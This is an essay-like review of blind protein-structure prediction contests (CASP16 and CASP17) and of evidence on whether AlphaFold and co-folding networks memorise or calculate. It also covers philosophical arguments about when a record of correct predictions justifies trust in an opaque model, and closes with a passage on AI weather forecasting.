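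For another target, part of a bacterial defence system, most groups predicted the structured regions correctly but got the direction of one loop wrong. The loop binds to a partner protein and may take its shape only when the partner is there.

### Antibodies

An antibody recognises a foreign molecule, its antigen, by fitting against part of its surface. Drug developers would like to predict this fit, but the usual evolutionary evidence is missing. An antibody and a virus protein have not evolved together over millions of years, so they have no paired mutations to indicate which of their residues touch.

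The 2024 round had eight such targets, three of them with nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments from animals such as llamas. On five of the eight, 95% of the DockQ scores were at or below 0.25. On the worst target, 95% were at or below 0.03, so nearly everyone had put the nanobody in the wrong place. The 95th-percentile scores on the other three were 0.58, 0.88 and 0.91, so these methods can work on some antibodies.

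The assessors had to change the scoring here as well. Many of these complexes contain several antibody chains, which fit together in a standard way that any program can copy. Under the usual scoring, a model could have earned a good mark for fitting those chains together while attaching the antibody to the wrong side of the virus protein, so Zhang and colleagues counted only the contacts between the antibody and the virus protein.

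One group, kozakovvajda, did much better than the rest, with a success rate above 60%. It used docking, an older technique in which a program tries many positions of one molecule against another and calculates how well they fit physically. It then refined the results with versions of AlphaFold. One success was a llama nanobody bound to human haemoglobin, for which 95% of the scores were no higher than 0.2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues caution that they cannot tell how much of the success came from docking and how much from extensive sampling. The number of targets is also very small. A method that succeeds on five of eight could have a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and Zhang and colleagues decline to call the result a breakthrough.

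### RNA

RNA is a chain like a protein, but its links are four kinds of nucleotide, and it folds mainly because these pair up. CASP added RNA structures in 2022 to see whether deep learning would work as well on them as on proteins. It did not, nor did it in 2024, on 42 targets. Without a known structure of a related RNA, almost all the 2024 models were poor, and the best deep-learning methods did no better than traditional ones. The best scores were no higher than in 2022.

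Most models reproduced the standard Watson–Crick pairs, which form the double helices, but did badly on the irregular pairs that help give the molecule its overall shape. For one target, the closest model had nearly all the standard pairs but none of the six irregular pairs found by experiment, and it included one irregular pair that the real molecule does not have.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. They also think RNA may be inherently harder to predict because its parts interact differently. The contest cannot distinguish between these explanations because there is no RNA archive as large as the protein archive to train on. The best group, Vfold, combined AlphaFold 3 with a physics-based method. A later RNA competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, led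 CASP's organisers to the same conclusions about deep learning and the need for related structures.

### Drug-like molecules

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand, and they call its position and shape in the protein its pose. For the 2024 round, the drug companies Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia supplied structures from their own projects, so for the first time entrants could test their methods on sets of compounds that chemists had made while looking for drugs.

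In CASP16, thirty groups predicted poses for 229 protein–ligand pairs. Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues scored them with a version of LDDT that checks distances between the ligand and the protein around it (*Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, 2025). The best groups averaged 0.69 out of 1, mostly by copying from known structures of similar pairs. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.80. Entrants had no suitable version of it during the contest, so the assessors ran it themselves, which means its predictions were not blind in CASP's strict sense.

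Whether 0.80 is good enough depends on the use. Researchers in the field usually count a pose as correct if its RMSD is below 2.5 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would accept an error that large, and suggest 1 Å. AlphaFold 3's median was just over 1 Å, so about half of its poses were adequate by this standard. Its average was nearly 2 Å because a substantial number of poses were badly wrong. For almost every pair, though, at least one group had an accurate model, so a chemist who could reliably choose between programs could do better than with any single program.

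Entrants also had to predict how strongly the ligands bind. The assessors compared the predicted and measured rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A random ranking gives a τ of about 0 and a perfect one gives 1. The best result was 0.42, meaning that about 71% of pairs were in the right order. To find out how well a perfect method could do, Gilson and colleagues added random errors typical of such experiments to the measurements and compared the altered rankings with the original. The average τ was about 0.73, or roughly 86% of pairs, so the shortfall was much larger than measurement error would explain. In a second stage, entrants received the measured structures of the complexes, but their rankings did not improve. The main problem therefore cannot have been wrong poses, and was probably the methods for estimating binding strength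 from a pose.

This category also had a leak. In February 2025, after the conference, the assessors learned that five of the 25 structures of the coronavirus's main protease had been in the Protein Data Bank well before the deadline. They removed the five and recalculated the results. The leak shows that CASP's secrecy depends on every contributor keeping track of what is already public, and that people can catch mistakes later when the list of targets is open.

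Nearly all the pairs were also fairly similar to complexes already in the archive. The assessors rated each complex's similarity to its closest match there from 0 to 1, and the company targets ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. Only one target, a ligand bound to the human protein WDR55, rated 0. One group got its pose right, but a single case is very weak evidence of how methods perform on new chemistry.

### Proteins with more than one shape

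Many proteins change shape as they work, and since 2022 CASP has tried to test whether programs can predict the alternative shapes. That year, several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would make two copies of a protein exchange parts, an arrangement nobody had seen before. In 2024, the assessors regarded five of ten targets with distinct shapes as partial successes. Entrants predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one of them, a barrel-shaped channel protein called a porin, and the archive already contained distant relatives of it in the same state.

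Scoring is difficult in this category because a predicted shape that matches neither measured shape may still be real, but not yet captured by any laboratory. For flexible regions, CASP tried comparing predictions with two kinds of measurement averaged over many molecules instead. The test case was a six-residue linker between two domains of a bacterial protein, in two versions. Entrants could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with the proportion of time the linker spends in each. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement, and those that fitted one kind best did not rank highly on the other.

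### Choosing targets that AlphaFold finds hard

By 2026 the organisers saw little point in repeating tests that AlphaFold usually passed. For CASP17 they asked laboratories for immune complexes, RNA and DNA, ligands with new chemistry, molecules that take several shapes, and proteins that are very large or have few known relatives. CASP told the laboratories that a target is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can make a high-quality model of it, but "If it struggles, we want it." Partway through the season, CASP (2026) had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets, and 269 groups had registered.

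Choosing targets by whether a particular program fails on them makes the contest more useful to developers but less useful to someone who wants to know how far to trust an ordinary prediction. CASP's targets were never a random sample of proteins, but the organisers had not previously chosen them this way. A low average score in 2026 would not mean that AlphaFold had become worse or that it is usually wrong.

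The rule also distorts comparisons between programs. Suppose AlphaFold 3 and a rival each predict 80 out of 100 proteins correctly, and their failures are unrelated. If the organisers select the 20 proteins on which AlphaFold 3 fails, it gets none right and the rival gets about 16. The rival would seem far better although the two are equally reliable. A success on such a target still shows that someone can solve a problem AlphaFold 3 could not. To estimate how often AlphaFold 3 succeeds in general, researchers would have to test it on proteins chosen without regard to its performance, such as all those whose structures the archive releases in a given month.

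Prediction ended on 11 September 2026, and CASP (2026) scheduled the results for the day before its conference opened in Rome on 30 November. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported some of the rankings that day. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects among their models. The information came from the supercomputer centre and gives ranks without accuracy figures. A team could come first on immune complexes by solving only two if every other team solved one, so the ranking does not show whether predictions of antibodies have become dependable.

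### Remembering or calculating

CASP's ordinary scoring exposed the weaknesses on RNA, antibodies and binding strength because the predictions were wrong. The scores show much less about how a program reached a correct prediction. A network that reuses a similar structure from its training data gets the same score for a correct prediction as one that calculates the structure from chemistry. The two would behave differently on molecules unlike the training data, and several research groups have built tests to tell them apart.

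In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on proteins that can take two quite different folds. In the bacterial protein RfaH, one of the best-known examples, a whole domain changes from helices to strands. A program that had learned the energies of protein shapes should find both folds. They generated more than 280,000 models with several versions of AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3, and found both folds for 35% of the proteins whose structures were probably in the training data. They then made about as many models of seven fold-switching proteins from outside the training data, and AlphaFold succeeded with one. AlphaFold2's confidence scores also tended to favour models that did not match the measured alternative folds.

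The difference between 35% and one in seven is weak evidence by itself, because a true success rate of 35% in both groups would still produce one or no successes in seven about 23% of the time. The failure of the confidence scores matters more in practice, because a biologist relying on them would have discarded the correct second fold even when AlphaFold produced it.

Other researchers have evidence against memorisation. Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, divided the alignment into groups of similar sequences and ran AlphaFold2 on each group separately. It then produced both folds of several proteins, including KaiB, part of the daily clock of cyanobacteria. The researchers also designed three mutations to switch one version of KaiB from one fold to the other, and confirmed the switch in the laboratory.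 Porter's group, which had carried out the memorisation study, disputes that the method works by detecting evolutionary signals. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it is controversial whether networks succeed only when all the relevant shapes were in their training data. The exchange of parts that groups predicted in 2022 suggests that networks sometimes succeed without this, but it is only one case.

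Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested ligand predictions more directly in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding networks, which predict a protein and its ligand together. One main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. In one version, they substituted glycine, which has almost no side chain, for the residues that hold the ATP in place. This removed most of the attraction. In another, they substituted phenylalanine, whose bulky side chain fills the pocket. The networks still tended to put the ATP where it sits in the normal enzyme, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's.

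No laboratory measured these altered proteins. The researchers inferred from chemistry what should happen, and a protein with so many changes might not even fold properly. Training had also not required the networks to learn about such proteins, because natural selection and crystallographers both favour proteins that work. But two atoms cannot occupy the same space in any protein, so the overlaps are errors whatever the real molecule would do. The result matters to drug developers because viruses and tumours often become resistant to a drug through a mutation in the pocket, and a network whose predictions depend little on the pocket's residues would show the drug still bound.

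In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested four co-folding networks on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 well-measured protein–ligand pairs that became public after the networks' training data ended. They measured how closely each pair's pocket and ligand pose resembled anything in the earlier archive. Accuracy fell sharply as the pairs became less familiar, and the researchers concluded that the networks largely memorise poses. The networks did somewhat better on ligands such as cofactors, which bind to many different proteins and so appear in many pockets in the training data.

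Unfamiliar pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as larger or more flexible ligands. A fall in accuracy with distance from the training data therefore does not prove that a model is copying memorised examples. Users can still check how similar their own protein and ligand are to known cases before they trust a pose. Three of the researchers behind the benchmark also helped to assess CASP16, where only one target was entirely new. Because accuracy falls on unfamiliar pairs, AlphaFold 3's score of 0.80 in that contest is best read as an estimate for familiar drug targets.

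### What inspection of the networks adds

In the stress tests, researchers use a network's mistakes to infer what it has learned, without examining its internal workings. Roney and Ovchinnikov, cited earlier for evidence of a learned energy function, used a more targeted version of this approach. They ran AlphaFold2 without an alignment and gave it a candidate structure for the protein as a template, with the side chains removed. Some candidates were nearly right and others badly wrong. AlphaFold2 gave higher confidence scores to better candidates, and its ranking compared well with those of established energy functions. Without an alignment it had no evolutionary evidence about which residues touch, so it must have learned something general about what a plausible protein looks like.

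This can be reconciled with the finding that AlphaFold2's confidence fails on proteins with two folds, because the tasks differ. A network can recognise a badly built model from a rough estimate of energy, but the two folds of a switching protein are both well built and may have nearly equal energies, so distinguishing them takes a more precise estimate. Yuan and colleagues similarly infer that AlphaFold has learned some physical and chemical rules, because it can predict a small fraction of natural proteins accurately without any alignment. They suggest that these rules may be sufficient for those proteins but not for others.

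Lu and colleagues induced hairpins by changing the charge information inside a folding network, which is more direct evidence that such networks use chemistry, at least in short stretches of a chain. Masters and colleagues found that co-folding networks can ignore much larger chemical changes in a binding pocket. Both findings can be right, since the experiments involved different networks and different tasks. A network may use chemistry when familiar structures leave the answer open, but disregard it when a familiar pocket strongly suggests one answer.

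Inspection can also reveal faults that do not affect any score. The chemically impossible link that Liu and colleagues found from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds may be one. If glycine and histidine often occur near real disulfide bonds in natural proteins, the network may still predict every protein in a contest correctly. The fault would cause errors only in a protein where that association does not hold, perhaps an artificial one. A researcher could test this by designing such a protein, running the network on it and then comparing the prediction with the measured structure.

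## What a record of correct predictions justifies without insight

A biologist who believes AlphaFold's prediction for an unmeasured protein is relying on the system's past successes. Written out in full, the reasoning has five premises:

1. AlphaFold's predictions matched the measured structures in most of the cases that people checked.
2. The matches did not come from access to the answers or from fitting the system to them.
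3. People checked enough cases to estimate how often the system fails.
4. The new protein resembles the checked ones in whatever affects accuracy.
5. A method that is usually right about such proteins gives people good reason to believe its output, even if nobody can follow how it works.

The conclusion is that the biologist has good reason to believe the new prediction, with about the same risk of error as before. Anyone can recalculate the recorded matches with experiment, but each of the other premises is open to doubt.

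### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say a theory predicts an observation if nobody used the observation to build the theory, and accommodates it if somebody did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Some philosophers have held that only predicted evidence counts. Others, including the economist John Maynard Keynes, saw no difference in principle between predicted and accommodated evidence.

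Most people intuitively think a theory gains more support from predicting data than from accommodating data already known. *State of the field*, a survey of why novel prediction matters, discusses an imaginary scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already gathered. Her behaviour seems close to fabricating results, which would be odd if accommodation were worth just as much as prediction.

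Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting, in which a theory fits the random errors in its data as well as the pattern. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line, each with a small error. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through all ten points, but it also fits the errors and may miss the eleventh measurement by a wide margin. A straight line misses most of the ten by a little and will probably come closer to the eleventh. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it is done without guarding against overfitting.

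Anyone can see that the polynomial is suspect by counting its coefficients. AlphaFold2 has millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they store a general rule or remembered cases. Blind prediction therefore matters more for an opaque system than for a theory people can inspect.

On Hitchcock and Sober's view, DeepMind could in principle have guarded against overfitting equally well without a formal contest. It could have set some known structures aside, never used them to make any choice about the system, and tested the finished system on them. But outsiders would have had to take DeepMind's word that nobody had looked at those structures, whereas in CASP other people held the answers.

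### Severe tests

Mayo (2000) criticises accounts of evidence that consider only the logical relation between data and hypothesis. Scientists also need to know how the data were produced. For example, 64 good predictions out of 96 are impressive only if the predictors worked blind, without having seen the structures.

In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo develops the idea of a severe test. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. Karl Popper had already urged scientists to try hard to refute their own conjectures. Mayo uses probability to assess how hard they tried.

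CASP14 was a severe test of the claim that the best predictions score above 90 on more than half of all proteins like those it included. The best predictions reached that mark on 64 of the 96 units, or about two thirds. If the true rate were only 50% and the units were independent, the chance of 64 or more passes would be less than one in a thousand. The same result only weakly supports the claim that the rate is above 65%, because 64 or more units would pass about 40% of the time if the true rate were exactly 65%.

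CASP14 was a severe test of accuracy because the best methods had failed earlier rounds for more than two decades. AlphaFold2's high score was only weak evidence that it had learned physics, since a network that assembled shapes from memorized fragments might have scored just as well.

### How much 96 results can establish

The share of units that passed is an estimate of how often the best predictions would pass on proteins of this kind. Its standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, is

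SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n the number of tests. For 64 of 96, this is √(0.667 × 0.333 / 96), or about 0.048. Going roughly two standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 76%. (A method that produces such intervals captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.) Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for moderate samples, gives 57% to 75%.

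This calculation treats the units as independent, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues obtained the 96 units from only 52 experimental structures. Statisticians can allow for this with an effective number of tests:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of units per structure, about 1.85, and ρ is the correlation between results on units from the same structure. If ρ were 0.5, the 96 units would be equivalent to about 67 independent tests, and the interval would widen to 55–77%. If units from one structure always passed or failed together, they would be equivalent to 52 tests, with an interval of 53–78%. The formula assumes that every structure supplied about the same number of units, but one giant polymerase supplied nine, so the real interval could be a little wider.

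An uncertainty of ten points either way hardly affects the comparison between AlphaFold2 and its rivals. It is a greater problem for someone who wants to rule out failures. If a system fails in a fraction p of independent cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

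(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

AlphaFold2 did at least as well as the average entrant on all 92 units it had to predict. With no failures in 92 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (3/92) at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would do worse than the average entrant on about 600 of the roughly 20,000 human proteins. In a later study, its models of nine small proteins all fitted the raw NMR data. With only nine trials, the failure rate could be up to 28% at the same confidence level.

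To exclude a failure rate of one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. At 96 units every two years, CASP would take more than 60 years to supply 3,000. The Protein Data Bank can supply them much sooner, but a test on public structures relies on someone's records of what the system was trained on.

The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for a computer system cannot simply assume its results are correct when an error could have serious moral or legal consequences. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that value judgments about such consequences affect how much of a problem opacity is. A crystallographer who tries a wrong model in molecular replacement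 usually loses only some time, because the model won't fit the diffraction data. A company that spends years developing a drug for a pocket that doesn't exist loses far more, so it needs either a longer record of correct predictions or an experiment of its own.

### When the new cases differ

No number of trials helps if the new cases differ from the tested ones in a way that matters. The Ariane 5 rocket is an example, which *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) uses in discussing software errors. Engineers had reused a guidance module that worked properly on Ariane 4. The module converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The number stayed within this limit on Ariane 4, so more flights of that rocket would not have revealed the fault. Ariane 5 flew differently, the number exceeded the limit, and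 the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

Often the change is milder. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. This can make a model less accurate, because most models are approximations that work best near the data they were fitted to. For example, a straight line may closely match a short stretch of a curve but be far off beyond it.

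If researchers know the success rate for each kind of case, they can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix:

new rate = Σ q_k r_k

where q_k is the share of kind k in the new population and r_k is the success rate on that kind. In CASP14, about 30% of the 23 hardest units, or seven, had a best score above 90. The other 73 units must then account for 57 of the 64 passes, a rate of 78%. A biologist for whom half of all proteins are of the hardest kind should expect a rate of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 78% = 54%, and one who studies only the hardest kind should expect 30%. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since the hardest proteins also had the least accurate reference structures.

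The calculation needs a measured rate for every kind of case. The 2020 contest provided none for RNA or for binding pockets with altered residues, and AlphaFold's record on natural proteins did not carry over to either.

Someone must also choose the right kinds of cases to test, which is difficult when nobody knows what the system responds to. Durán recalls an image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. It would pass any test in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The people running the test might sort the photographs by the animal's age or breed without thinking to sort them by whether they showed snow.

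### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Some philosophers doubt that even a long, blind and relevant record of correct predictions justifies belief in the next output. The discussion usually starts from Paul Humphreys's definitions of opacity. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of the process relevant to justifying its result, and essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know them. AlphaFold meets the second, stricter definition, but so do most large computer simulations, including those based on well-understood physics.

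Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018) distinguishes two obstacles to knowing the steps of a computer simulation. The computer may generate and discard the steps too quickly for a person to access them, or the steps may be accessible but too numerous to check in a lifetime. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe a simulation's results.

Durán and Formanek's alternative starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism, which Durán has since extended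 to algorithms in general.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require people to have reasons for thinking the process reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons. The strongest combines verification (checking that a program solves its equations correctly) with validation (comparing its results with measurements). The others are agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures with similar methods, and expert judgement, which they consider rather weak by itself.

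AlphaFold has no equations of folding to check its output against, so the case for it depends heavily on validation. Agreement between models provides less support than usual. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented whole populations on a grid. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak and differed by 5 to 10% on how many people would fall ill. Because they worked so differently, a shared mistake about the timing was less likely. In recent rounds of CASP, most entrants have used versions of AlphaFold, so when they agree they may share the same error. Programs that rate predicted structures without the experimental answer are not a dependable substitute, since nearly all of them failed to pick out DeepMind's much better predictions for coronavirus proteins in 2020.

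If we need reasons to believe a method is reliable, the checks that supply those reasons may be unreliable too. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. For target T1029, the NMR structure was wrong, and researchers found the mistake by going back to the spectra. In practice, the chain ends at a measurement that nobody currently has reason to doubt.

Humphreys favoured a reliabilist approach, but he later objected to judging reliability by frequency alone. An algorithm may make an error so rare that it hardly changes the success rate, yet so serious that people should stop trusting the algorithm. Durán gives the example of a face recognition algorithm with an excellent record that identifies the wrong person once in a criminal case. If the court also has DNA evidence, it can catch the mistake, but if the algorithm is the main evidence, an innocent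 person may go to prison.

Durán replies that such an error exposes a particular fault in the grounds for trust, an indicator of reliability that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He also says people should have conditions for suspending or revising their trust. For Ariane 5, the missing indicator was a check of the old module against the new rocket's flight dynamics.

The reply is convincing where people can find the fault. Investigators of the Ariane accident could trace it to one conversion step. With deep learning, people often cannot find the fault, and Durán himself quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complains that users do not know whether a wrong answer comes from the program, the method or a change in the environment. Without a diagnosis, they also do not know in which other cases to stop trusting the system. Nor can they rely on counting correct results, because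 ruling out an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials.

### Outputs that someone tests afterwards

Opacity is less of a problem when scientists use a system only to get ideas. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses the traditional distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, and if experiments support the hypothesis, nobody needs to know how the dream produced it.

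In Duede's first example, from knot theory, mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to its signature, a number from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three inputs that most affected the network's error, formulated a conjecture, found exceptions, and proved a corrected version. Readers can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved.

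In his second example, a network learned to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that did not, it rated the first as more likely about 85% of the time, against 58% for the best existing theory. Researchers compared its maps with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant, and none was an input or output of the network. Duede argues that the improved theory has to be justified by its agreement with physics and earthquake data, regardless of what happens inside the network.

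Lupas's team used AlphaFold2 in much the same way to solve the structure of the receptor Af1503, because the team could check the predicted model against X-ray data. A biologist who reasons directly from a structure in AlphaFold's database is instead treating the output itself as the finding. Duede thinks opacity is a real obstacle to justifying such a finding, and in a footnote he gives protein folding as an example, citing the first AlphaFold. He accepts that accuracy on unseen data gives some support, but says this typically falls short of what most disciplines demand.

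That seems too strict for structural biology. For about 70 years, doctors prescribed aspirin because patients got better, although nobody knew how it relieved pain. Biologists who use an AlphaFold prediction know roughly how often similar predictions have been right, and they have a confidence score for each residue. This is enough to justify believing the prediction, with as much caution as the record and the scores call for. Duede's position is stronger for proteins unlike any in the tests, because the record gives little guidance about them and the reasons behind the prediction are unavailable.

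### Evidence that connects the model to the world

A justified belief that a protein has a certain shape does not amount to understanding. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher of science Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents.

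She begins with a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This showed that mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods, but even full knowledge of the model was not enough to show that they do. For that, researchers had to study how real people choose where to live, which they did only years later.

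Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so they can use the network to understand why a mole needs a biopsy. However, it was trained mainly on photographs of white skin and is unreliable on other skin. Another network predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test reveals little. For other diseases, its predictions may depend on doctors' decisions to order tests rather than on anything in the patient's body.

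The last network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones, and no evidence connected its success to the proposed cause.

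For AlphaFold, part of the link between the model and real proteins is well established. Biologists know why paired mutations suggest that two residues touch, and thousands of measured structures connect the predictions to real proteins. Yet AlphaFold has not provided a good understanding of folding, which suggests that link uncertainty is not the only obstacle.

The explanation in Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) fits this case better. She regards machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in data without giving their causes. Such models already have an empirical link to the world, but scientists do not know the causal mechanisms behind the regularities. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty. Johannes Kepler's laws, an older example, described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity.

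Sullivan could answer that it depends on the question. AlphaFold helps a biologist understand why a drug binds to an enzyme, because the predicted shape shows a pocket of the right size. It does not help explain why the chain folds into that shape. To answer the first question, the biologist needs only an accurate structure, however it was obtained.

### Predicting structures and understanding folding

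Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that researchers in many fields confuse explanation with prediction by assuming that a model which explains well must also predict well. People can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a model which predicts well must explain well. A falling barometer predicts storms well but does not cause them, so holding its needle still would not prevent a storm.

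People disagree about whether AlphaFold2 solved protein folding partly because they disagree about what counts as a solution. When Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the problem solved, they mean that a computer can now calculate a single protein's structure from its sequence. They point out that by an older, looser standard, which requires only the right backbone fold, the problem was already solved for most targets in 2018. Some critics think a solution should also explain how a protein folds. The idea that a chain needs a specific pathway to fold goes back to a 1968 paper and prompted decades of research. The CASP organisers reject that idea, but people can still ask how a protein folds without accepting that it needs a specific pathway.

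Both sides can therefore agree that laboratories needing a protein's structure have most of what they wanted, but that physicists who want to know how the forces between atoms produce that structure do not. This difference is lost when people call the problem solved without saying which problem they mean.

The organisers called AlphaFold2's result probably the first solution of a serious scientific problem by artificial intelligence, but acknowledged the unease at not knowing "what the machine is doing". They thought AlphaFold2 generalised from its training data about as widely as a physicist's force field, which applies to every arrangement of atoms, including untried ones. However, they inferred this from its accuracy on the test proteins. A physicist can often say where a force field should fail. For example, one whose equations treat chemical bonds as fixed should fail when bonds form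 or break. Nobody can yet derive such limits for AlphaFold2 from its weights.

### What knowledge of the mechanism would add

Knowing how a system works can show where it will fail before anyone has seen it fail there. An engineer who knew about the 16-bit conversion could have calculated the velocity at which the Ariane module would stop working and compared it with Ariane 5's planned trajectory, but could not have worked out that velocity from the record of successful flights alone.

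Such knowledge can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose researchers want to rule out an overall failure rate of one in a thousand, and have good reason to believe that a system fails only on a particular 1% of cases. An overall rate of one in a thousand would then mean a rate of one in ten within that 1%, which they can rule out with about 30 successful tests on those cases, instead of 3,000 on cases of all kinds. If they are wrong about where the system fails, the 30 tests will give them false confidence.

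People have some of this knowledge about AlphaFold. They know it relies on evolutionary evidence, so they had reason to expect the trouble most entrants had with antibodies in 2024. For the same reason, they can expect AlphaFold2 to do worse on proteins with few known relatives, but only as a rough rule, because it predicted some of these accurately from a single sequence.

Expert forecasts based on a general idea of the mechanism have also been wrong about AlphaFold. In 2008 CASP added a refinement category, in which entrants try to improve models that are already roughly right. The organisers assumed that methods based on patterns in known structures would eventually reach a limit, and that only calculating the physical forces could provide atomic accuracy. In 2020 only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average, and none came close to the accuracy AlphaFold2 achieved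 directly. The organisers concluded that their assumption was probably wrong.

They had reasoned from what such methods could do in general, without a detailed account of how this network worked. Such an account would have to let researchers predict which proteins AlphaFold gets wrong, and they could test it by making those predictions before the structures are known. If the predictions were right, biologists could apply the account to proteins unlike those in any contest, where AlphaFold's past successes are little help.

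## Blind tests in other sciences and the conditions they need

Scientists in other fields also use systems whose workings they cannot follow, and some have copied CASP's design to test them. How much they learn depends on the field. CASP worked because protein structure prediction met eight conditions:

1. An answer exists that does not depend on the predictor, because otherwise a match would show only that the predictor agrees with itself.
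2. The answer arrives within months, since developers replace their systems so often that a verdict after ten years would concern a system nobody uses.
3. The organisers can hide the answer until the deadline for predictions has passed, because people who can see it may fit their methods to it without meaning to.
4. There are many comparable cases, because a handful of successes may be luck.
5. Experts agree on a score that needs none of the predictor's concepts, so assessors can calculate it without knowing how the predictor works.
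6. Wrong answers in the test do little harm, so people can let an unproven system fail.
7. The test cases resemble the ones people will later use the system for, because its error rate may be quite different elsewhere.
8. A neutral body runs the test, since an organiser with a stake in the result could choose easy cases or keep quiet about bad scores.

A blind test can still be useful if it does not meet all of these conditions. CASP itself did not meet them all when it scored AlphaFold2 against a faulty NMR structure.

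### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasts are natural blind predictions, because nobody can look up next week's weather. Traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. Newer AI programs learn from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere follows another.

GraphCast, an AI program from Google DeepMind, takes the weather now and six hours ago, predicts the next six hours, and repeats this step until it reaches ten days. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained it on weather from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on 2018. It was more accurate than the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length they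 compared.

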